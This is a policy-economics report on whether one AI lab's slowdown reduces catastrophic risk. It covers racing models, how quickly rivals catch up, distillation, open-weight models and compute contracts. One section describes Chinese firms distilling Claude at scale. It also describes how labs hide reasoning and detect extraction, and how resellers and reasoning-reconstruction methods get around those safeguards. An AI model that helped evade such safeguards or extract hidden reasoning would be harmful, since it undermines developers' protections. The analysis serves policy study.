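Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead assume that two firms share a hazard that depends only on the more capable one. If the same were true of three equally advanced labs, one could stop completely without lowering the risk, as long as the others carried on. If its rivals still slowed from 50% to 35%, as they do in Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to only about 70%. This figure is rough because the rivals' incentives would also change.

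Which assumption fits better depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If an AI could escape control at any lab that runs a sufficiently capable one, three labs are more dangerous than two. But if the labs all use similar methods, they may all make the same mistake at the same level of capability. A second and third lab would then add little to the danger from the first, and the risk would depend mainly on how far the frontier had moved. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the effect of one lab's near-total stop would be below Gan's 18 points but above zero.

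### When labs can watch each other and respond

Gan's labs each choose a research share once and never revise it, so they cannot offer to stay slow for as long as their rivals do. For the same reason, a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold in the model. At the coordinated share, one more month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by breaking the pledge.

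In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate g, measured against a top development speed of 1, and danger appears only when the frontier moves ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh then compare the hazard of racing with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even if both could count on the other to stay level with safety, each would earn more by racing.
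- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does best by pacing if its rival will pace too, and by racing if its rival will race regardless.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by pausing briefly even against a rival that never slows.

In one example from the middle range, the leader starts level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows, and the rival catches up and then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader gets a short safe period, loses its lead and ends up with a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but a leader that expects its rival to keep racing still won't slow down.

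Even when the danger is high, the leader keeps racing if capability is already far ahead of safety, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Pacing also requires that firms can see each other's progress. A firm that can develop models in secret before deploying them can build a lead that its rival discovers too late. In the middle range, firms then keep pacing only if the secret period is short enough. This is a serious problem for a compute throttle at companies that already use new models internally before releasing them, because outsiders cannot see the throttle.

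Even a lab that can see what its rivals are doing may keep going if it doesn't trust them to stop. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and answered "I think so." In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms are in this position when the danger is high, each wanting to stop if and only if the other does. But stopping is permanent in the model, and each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has more reason to wait for the rival to go first.

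This complicates the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and others make. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the comparison holds only when the risk of catastrophe is low. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), a player that expects the other to pause prefers to pause too, which a player in a prisoner's dilemma never does. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

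The race is then a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each prefers to catch a rabbit alone if the other won't help. Labs that trust each other to comply with an agreement therefore have no reason to cheat, but a lab acting alone still does worse by pausing if the others carry on. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be the better choice whatever the other side does.

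### Where the other models disagree

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They agree with Gan that more competitors make the race more dangerous, and they find that all firms race once their number passes a critical level, even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

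Two other models predict a more favorable response from rivals than Gan's does. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The 2013 model gives a similar result, as the fall from 50% to 12% shows. In both models, a developer gains speed by giving up safety, so it has a reason to restore some safety when pressure from a rival eases. Gan's labs can't do this because their safety share is fixed, so they can only be more careful by slowing down. Real labs can shift resources in either direction between speed and safety, so Gan may understate the benefit of one lab's restraint.

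The models also disagree about whether greater danger slows a race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain, in a model where firms adjust their speed continuously and can punish a rival that breaks away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds nearly the opposite, that higher risk widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy a dangerous system even though they expect a net loss. It models who deploys first when leading is rewarded more than following. If rivals can observe what a lab does, Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to compute throttling, because a lab can tighten or reverse a throttle from month to month.

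### Which conclusion the theory supports

These models support the conclusion that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Showing that it achieves nothing or does harm requires further assumptions. For restraint to achieve nothing, the danger must come only from the most advanced lab, and there must be an equally advanced rival that does not slow down at all.

In Gan's model, rivals speeding up isn't enough by itself to make one lab's slowdown increase the risk. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% and the two others raise theirs to the 95% limit, the risk falls from 75% to about 68%, because one source of danger has almost gone. If only the leading labs' danger counted, the same response would raise the risk to 81%.

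A pause by one lab could also cause harm by helping a less careful rival win. Lawfare cites Anthropic's warning that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is". This makes no difference among Gan's identical labs, but it can matter a great deal if the danger depends on who finishes first. Suppose a careful lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, its rival has a 50% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 35%. If the careful lab drops out, the risk rises to 50%, unless the rival becomes more careful because it faces less pressure. The withdrawal reduces the overall risk only if the rival's own risk falls below 35%.

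## How soon rivals catch up, and how much of their progress depends on the leader

A lab that stops its capability research stays ahead until a rival closes the gap. How long that takes depends on the size of the gap and on how much the rival was learning from the leader. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two measures of the gap. The lead, in the usual sense, is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Researchers can estimate the lead from test scores, but they have to forecast the catch-up time.

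### How large the leads are

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports a similar gap in its technical paper on V4, which compares the model to American ones about half a year older, according to McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

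The gap can look very different depending on the week and the test. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so the gap shrinks when a follower releases one and widens when the leader does. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which reached the top of a popular coding leaderboard within hours, and Axios then published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a joint American and British assessment put the same model about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

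OpenAI, Google and Meta trail Anthropic by less than the Chinese labs do, probably by a few months at most. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

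Release dates may understate the American lead over China, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models back while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to correct for this, which would make the true lead about nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate. Release dates could either overstate or understate one American lab's lead over another, because each has unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

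### Why a halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its lead

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is the passage of capability from leader to follower. Diffusion includes published ideas, hired staff, purchased data, theft and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the two sources of progress in one equation:

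follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader is far ahead, the follower has a lot to copy. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and in the end only the follower's own research moves it forward. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after this many months:

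catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + δG₀. At that speed it would cover the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the lead. Writing s for the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion before the halt, the two formulas combine into a simpler one:

catch-up time = lead × (−ln(1 − s)/s)

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If the lead is six months, catching up takes twice that long, which requires s to be about 80%. The follower starts closing the gap at its old pace but slows to a fifth of that pace by the end. Nearly a third of the gap remains after six months, and closing it takes another six.

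The leader gets almost no extra time against a near-equal rival. For example, a rival that is two months behind and gets 20% of its progress from diffusion catches up in 2.2 months, about a week longer than the leader's lead. The table gives other combinations, calculated from the same formula.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a six-month lead | Catch-up time with a two-month lead |
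|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 20% | 6.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months | 4.0 months |

The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model it accelerates, so a strong follower can catch up in less time than the lead. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when it covered the same ground. (For the same reason, catch-up time shrinks during a pause that both sides observe.)

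Gan infers the 80% from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take a year, and nobody has measured it directly. The estimate is sensitive to the length of the lead. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, while an eight-month lead implies 58%.

### How far a leader can slow down without losing first place

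A leader that slows without stopping keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ. The follower therefore gets closer to a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but never overtakes it. A slower leader eventually loses first place, unless one of them finishes the race before then.

In the 80% example, the leader can slow to about a fifth of its old speed before it risks being passed. But its lead shrinks well before that point. At half speed, the lead falls from six months of progress at the leader's old speed towards a little over two. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower could catch up in less than seven months, instead of 12.

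In Gan's full model, the threshold for staying ahead depends on research compute. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and both developers have equally good AI models to help with research, so the one with more effective research compute moves ahead. Gan calculates that the leader is sure to stay ahead only if it devotes at least 0.86% of its compute to research, compared with 50% at full speed. The follower overtakes it after about 20 months if the share is 0.5%, and after about 13.6 months if it is 0.06%, the share that Gan's three domestic labs would choose under a common rule.

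The 0.86% threshold is probably too low for competition between the United States and China. It implies that the follower has about 1/58 of the leader's effective research compute, but recent estimates put China's total AI compute at between 1/16 and 1/10 of America's. If both countries were equally efficient and, at full speed, used the same share of their compute for research, the threshold would be about 3% to 5%.

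For two labs with equal compute, the threshold is the full 50%. If one makes a lasting cut of any size to its research share, the other eventually passes it, unless the takeoff period ends first. After a small cut, this might take too long to affect who finishes first.

### How much Chinese labs gain from American ones

The most detailed estimate of how much Chinese labs depend on American ones comes from the Institute for Progress. As ChinaTalk describes it, the institute estimated that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

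80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison holds if each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so half of it is two doublings, or a factor of four.

Distillation lets a follower skip expensive trial and error. American labs now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distiller can train directly on the results. In a DeepSeek experiment, training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The Institute for Progress used DeepSeek's distillation experiments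 to calibrate its estimate, but they show how much a small model can learn from a strong one, not how much a large Chinese model gains from Claude.

Two other estimates are similar. The institute's policy report, published by IFP in August, uses a tenfold compute advantage and a lead of about eight months. It cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven months to that lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. American companies have an interest in a high estimate because they are asking the government to help them stop distillation.

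ChinaTalk argues that the total benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only part of it. Its author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind someone reduces wind resistance. A follower can wait for the leader to show which methods work and then use them with less compute. It can also buy training data and practice tasks for which leading labs paid a premium months earlier.

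Rivals also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several labs likewise followed with their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

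The companies' disclosures show that distillation is happening on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding by AI agents. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks, the skills that automated AI research needs most.

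Message counts don't measure how much the resulting models improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says the benefits are uneven and the likely impact of the campaigns disclosed in February is very mixed. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow that progress substantially. Toner also cautions that Chinese advances do not rest solely on theft.

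In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. He argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but would hardly ever let ByteDance pass it, and he acknowledged that giving it up was causing the company to fall behind. This is partial evidence that distillation matters, although nobody has published how many months ByteDance lost. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid angering the White House, according to a report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

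The compute figures also provide a rough check on the one-year catch-up time. If research speed rises with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can reach a quarter of the leader's speed on its own. To keep pace, it must get the other three quarters from diffusion. With a six-month lead, the simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 11 months. An elasticity of 0.25 would give about eight months, and an elasticity of 1 almost 18. A year is a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty is large.

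### What the labs have done to stop distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and run automated checks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests its model refuses as suspected distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive. Its early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

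Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers provide access to Claude through computers abroad, and some of them also sell their customers' conversations as training data. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that the labs struggle to stop this because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts.

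Rivals can also learn from a model whose reasoning is hidden. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on those reconstructions. When a software developer uses Claude for coding, Claude usually edits code and runs tests on the developer's own machine, so a distiller can copy those actions and check the resulting code without seeing the reasoning.

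The safeguards may nevertheless be widening the gap. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap, then three to six months, could grow to nine. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any change comes from the safeguards.

### Whether slowing the leader also slows its followers

If Chinese labs get much of their progress from American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can at times go faster than the boat towing them but never overtakes it.

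ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two policies. If the United States limited its labs' compute or their use of automated research, the author expects the country would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If labs instead kept developing at full speed but delayed each model's release by another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap would stay the same or grow. Throttling resembles only the first policy, so the more favourable result of the second does not apply to it.

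Both policies apply to every American lab. When one lab slows alone, Chinese companies can keep learning from the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation by Chinese firms. Diffusion then doesn't fade as it does in Gan's formula, because the other American labs are still advancing. Chinese labs would keep pace with them and reach the halted lab's level after roughly their usual lag, in seven to nine months instead of a year. A lab that stops alone would therefore gain few of the extra months that the formula predicts for a country whose labs all stop.

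A rival could catch up at once by stealing the leader's model weights, however slow its own research was. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. IFP writes that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. The risk of theft can also be a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that a country that slowed its research while rapidly improving security might end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels, because racing ahead with poor security could hand those capabilities to China almost immediately.

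When a leader stops advancing, matching it also takes less compute over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months, or every 2.9 months by a more conservative method. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need four halvings to catch up, or about eight to 12 months. Other researchers dispute rates this fast, and some of the past improvement came from copying leaders who were still advancing.

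Followers can also become more independent. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months if the follower's own research stays the same. But if the follower replaces the lost diffusion with its own research and keeps its original speed, so that 41% of its progress comes from diffusion instead of 81%, it catches up in 7.6 months. A successful crackdown on distillation could therefore lengthen the American lead at first but later produce rivals who no longer slow down when America does.

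China's shortage of chips limits how far this can go. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither China's large supply of electricity nor its researchers can make up for the shortage within the period of a slowdown. But distillation may loosen this constraint. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects distillation to matter more as AI begins to speed up AI research, because a copied model can then help with the follower's own research.

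### Which rivals would gain ground

The claim that slowing down lets rivals catch up is strongest when those rivals are other leading American labs. They have large amounts of compute, trail by a few months at most, and can keep making progress without the slowed lab's models. A lab with a two-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be slightly ahead when it resumed, but it would probably lose first place if it stopped for three months.

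Chinese labs would gain on a single halted lab more slowly than its American rivals would, over most of a year. They would gain much less on the United States as a whole, because the other American labs would still be advancing the frontier. A lab that cites competition with China as its reason for not slowing alone therefore needs a further argument, such as that its American rivals are about to slow as well or that their models are easier to steal than its own.

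If all American labs slowed together, China would become the main competitor. Qian quotes Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead allows. On the estimates above, a complete American halt could last between eight and 18 months before China caught up, and a partial slowdown could last longer. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing acceptable, and none had a clear answer.

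## Other providers, open-weight models and the chips a lab leaves unused

When one lab throttles its research, rival labs can carry on. So can university groups, start-ups and other companies that build AI, by using another seller's model or running an open-weight model themselves. Others may also use the chips the throttled lab gives up for their own research. These possibilities bear on the fourth premise, that the capability one lab holds back is available elsewhere.

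### Switching to another seller

A throttle delays a lab's next models but leaves its existing ones on sale. Outside researchers can keep using those models, and can use them more if the lab shifts the freed chips to serving customers. They don't have to buy from the lab directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude while also renting computing power to Anthropic and developing competing models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its dealings with the three companies' cloud businesses, Mint's *Explained* reports.

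The labs' terms of service limit this use somewhat. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. These terms are less of an obstacle to a university group that studies training methods and sells nothing. They are also hard to enforce, as the distillation of Claude through thousands of Chinese-run accounts shows.

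A researcher cut off from one lab's models could switch to another's with little loss. PostTrain Bench tests one part of AI research, how well an agent can improve a small model by training it further. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.9, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

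But customers can only switch to models that somebody has finished. If the throttled lab has a two-month lead, outside researchers would wait about two months for a competitor to match the delayed model, and longer if the competitor first kept its own model for internal use.

### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or limit how much computing power others use to run them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that wants to hold back part of an open model's ability must do so before release. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026. The released version solves 81%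 of the problems on one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

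Other general measures give a similar gap. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. However, Epoch AI's figures don't show the gap closing, since its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

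Open models are further behind on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse. Most of this evidence would fit a gap between released models of three to four months on popular benchmarks and six to eight months on less familiar tasks, though the leading labs' unreleased models are further ahead.

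### What the best open models can do in research

Open models became useful for serious work only recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few months later, matches the leading closed models on several coding tests but trails them on research.

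| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| PostTrain Bench (improving a small model) | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
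| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

K3.1 Pro looks weaker in real use than on the coding tests. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how users' own long tasks turn out, it came first among open models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

Research also requires choosing how to approach a problem, and open models may be weaker at that. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, first with instructions on how to do the analysis and then without. Without those instructions, closed models' average score fell by 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, and open models' fell by 0.38. But the open models were ones the researchers could run locally, and the two best had at most 122 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro. The result therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of the largest open models.

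A lag of several months matters more in automated research than in many other uses, because models improved at it quickly in 2026. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided doubled between March and October. If open models followed the same path seven months later, they would finish about half as many of these tasks unaided as OpenAI's agents.

### Where the withheld chips go

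Whether a throttle reduces the total amount of AI research depends partly on what the lab does with the compute it frees. Anthropic's filing gives the fullest public account of a lab's contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier version of the filing is for commitments that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay for even if it does not use the capacity. The table shows the largest commitments in the later public version, as Tom's Hardware lists them.

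| Supplier | Size and end date | What happens if Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion, five-year leases | It keeps paying rent unless one side defaults |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | It still owes the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | It still owes the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | It can leave only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
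| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | It can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Leaving the chips idle would therefore save almost nothing on most of these contracts. Anthropic would have good reason to use them to serve customers, who want more compute than it can supply. If research takes about 60% of its compute, halving that share would free 30% of the total. Serving paying customers took at most 27% in early 2026, so the freed chips could more than double that capacity. Each dollar spent on serving those customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. The extra customers would probably pay less than the average, but Anthropic could still use the income to buy more chips for research after the throttle.

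Giving customers more capacity could also help others build AI. For example, a start-up that uses Claude to write its training code would benefit from cheaper or more plentiful access. IFP proposes that pacing should move compute from the riskiest automated research either to customers and new applications or to research that makes AI safer. It favours giving customers more compute because this would spread the benefits of existing models.

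Moving the chips to safety research reduces the lab's own danger more than using them to serve customers. In Gan's model, half of a lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. A lab that moves 25% of its compute from capability research to safety raises its safety share from 5% to 30%, a sixfold increase, and learns 1.7 times as fast. After a year, that learning would cut the hazard at every later capability level to about 17% of its original value, compared with 36% if the same chips had served customers. Gan assumes this relationship rather than measuring it, and it is unknown how much additional compute speeds up safety research.

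If Anthropic gave up rented capacity, a rival might take it. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic and also develops the Grok models. At full delivery, its contract with Anthropic is worth about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the first half of 2026. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceXAI could train its own models on those chips or rent them to another lab. Cancelling requires 90 days' notice, so a six-week slowdown would end before the chips became available.

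The contracts with Google and Amazon could have a similar effect without a cancellation. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference. Unless other terms prevent it, the supplier could keep that money and use the spare chips itself or rent them to someone else. To be sure that withheld chips don't help a competitor, a lab should keep paying for them and either leave them idle or put them to another use.

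Less is known about the other labs. OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, but it expects to share the cost of its Stargate project, planned at $500 billion, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Google owns many of the chips it uses, so it would keep control of any compute it withheld from its researchers unless it rented that compute out, in which case part of it could go to Anthropic.

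### What it takes to run automated research

The main reply to the argument from open weights is that a downloaded model is only one part of a research programme. Someone also has to run it on a large scale and pay for the experiments it proposes.

Even running one copy takes specialised hardware. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes at standard precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than the memory of any consumer graphics card. Mozilla recommends running the model's predecessor, K3, on 64 or more AI chips. Smaller open models are easier to run but weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best open model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it. Most users instead pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

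The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of agent work a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over the same period. At list prices, a team of 100 people who each used as much as the median researcher would spend about $60 million a year. Mozilla found an open model that scored almost as well as Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If the team switched to that model and used the same number of tokens, the units of text for which providers charge, its bill would fall to about $18 million.

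A well-funded start-up or a government could afford that. The experiments and training runs are the greater obstacle. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. The team's annual budget for agents would cover less than two days of that spending.

Agent costs would also rise steeply as the programme grew or came to rely more on AI. If 1,000 researchers all used agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th percentile, the annual bill would be $5.75 billion at list prices. A lab pays much less than list price to run its own model. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Open weights also let outsiders avoid part of this markup, but only if they can get chips at a good price.

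Suppose an outside group had an open model as good as the leading lab's but only 1% of the lab's research compute. By Gan's equation, with a research elasticity of one half, the group would advance at a tenth of the lab's speed. If the lab halved its research compute, it would still advance about seven times as fast as the group. A real group would be even slower because its model would be some months old.

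Compute is also concentrated among a few organisations. By ChinaTalk's figure, even the Chinese labs have only about a sixteenth as much as the leading American labs. Epoch AI notes that frontier labs still use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so the hardware for another large programme exists. But running one would mean taking over many chips that already have other users. The organisations best placed to do this, such as Amazon, Meta and the largest Chinese companies, already develop strong models. Open weights therefore make the biggest difference to a newcomer with plenty of compute and no good model.

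The reply is much weaker when the concern is misuse, which can require very little compute. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Throttling can still delay stronger abilities that open models do not yet have.

### Why complete openness could slow the race

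Open publication seems likely to make throttling less effective, but Gan finds that labs would have no reason to race if they all published every capability finding immediately. In this version of the model, all labs work from the same frontier and finish at the same time.

If one of three competing labs speeds up and keeps its findings private, it can finish a month earlier than its rivals and improve its odds of winning the prize. It also adds danger for everyone, but only a third of what all three would add by speeding up. If it publishes everything, the same extra research lets all three labs finish a third of a month earlier, so its odds do not change.

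The lab's benefit from an earlier finish is now a third of what it was, which matches its third of the added danger. Because these fractions cancel, the lab weighs a full month's delay against the full reduction in the industry's hazard, as the labs would under a common rule. With Gan's numbers, they slow down as much as they would under that rule, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

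Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. One is that developers publish the weights after a delay, which gives them a head start. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. In Gan's contest, a 12-day delay improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 3%, but a four-month delay would improve them by 35%.

Labs also keep much of their research private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models, and even open releases leave out a great deal. None of the 16 notable open-weight models Mozilla counted came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source. A rival that downloads the weights can run the model without learning exactly how to make a better one.

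The third problem is that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic labs publish. Gan's paper leaves this out, so its result applies to labs in one country with no outside competitor. The paper also treats danger as the chance that AI escapes human control and does not count deliberate misuse by people who download the models.

In practice, the leading companies keep their findings private while some of those behind them publish. The leaders can learn from the published work without giving up their lead, so each still gains by racing. One lab publishing all its research would not change this for the others. Gan's result supports an agreement to publish everything more than the open releases of 2026.

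### China's draft export controls

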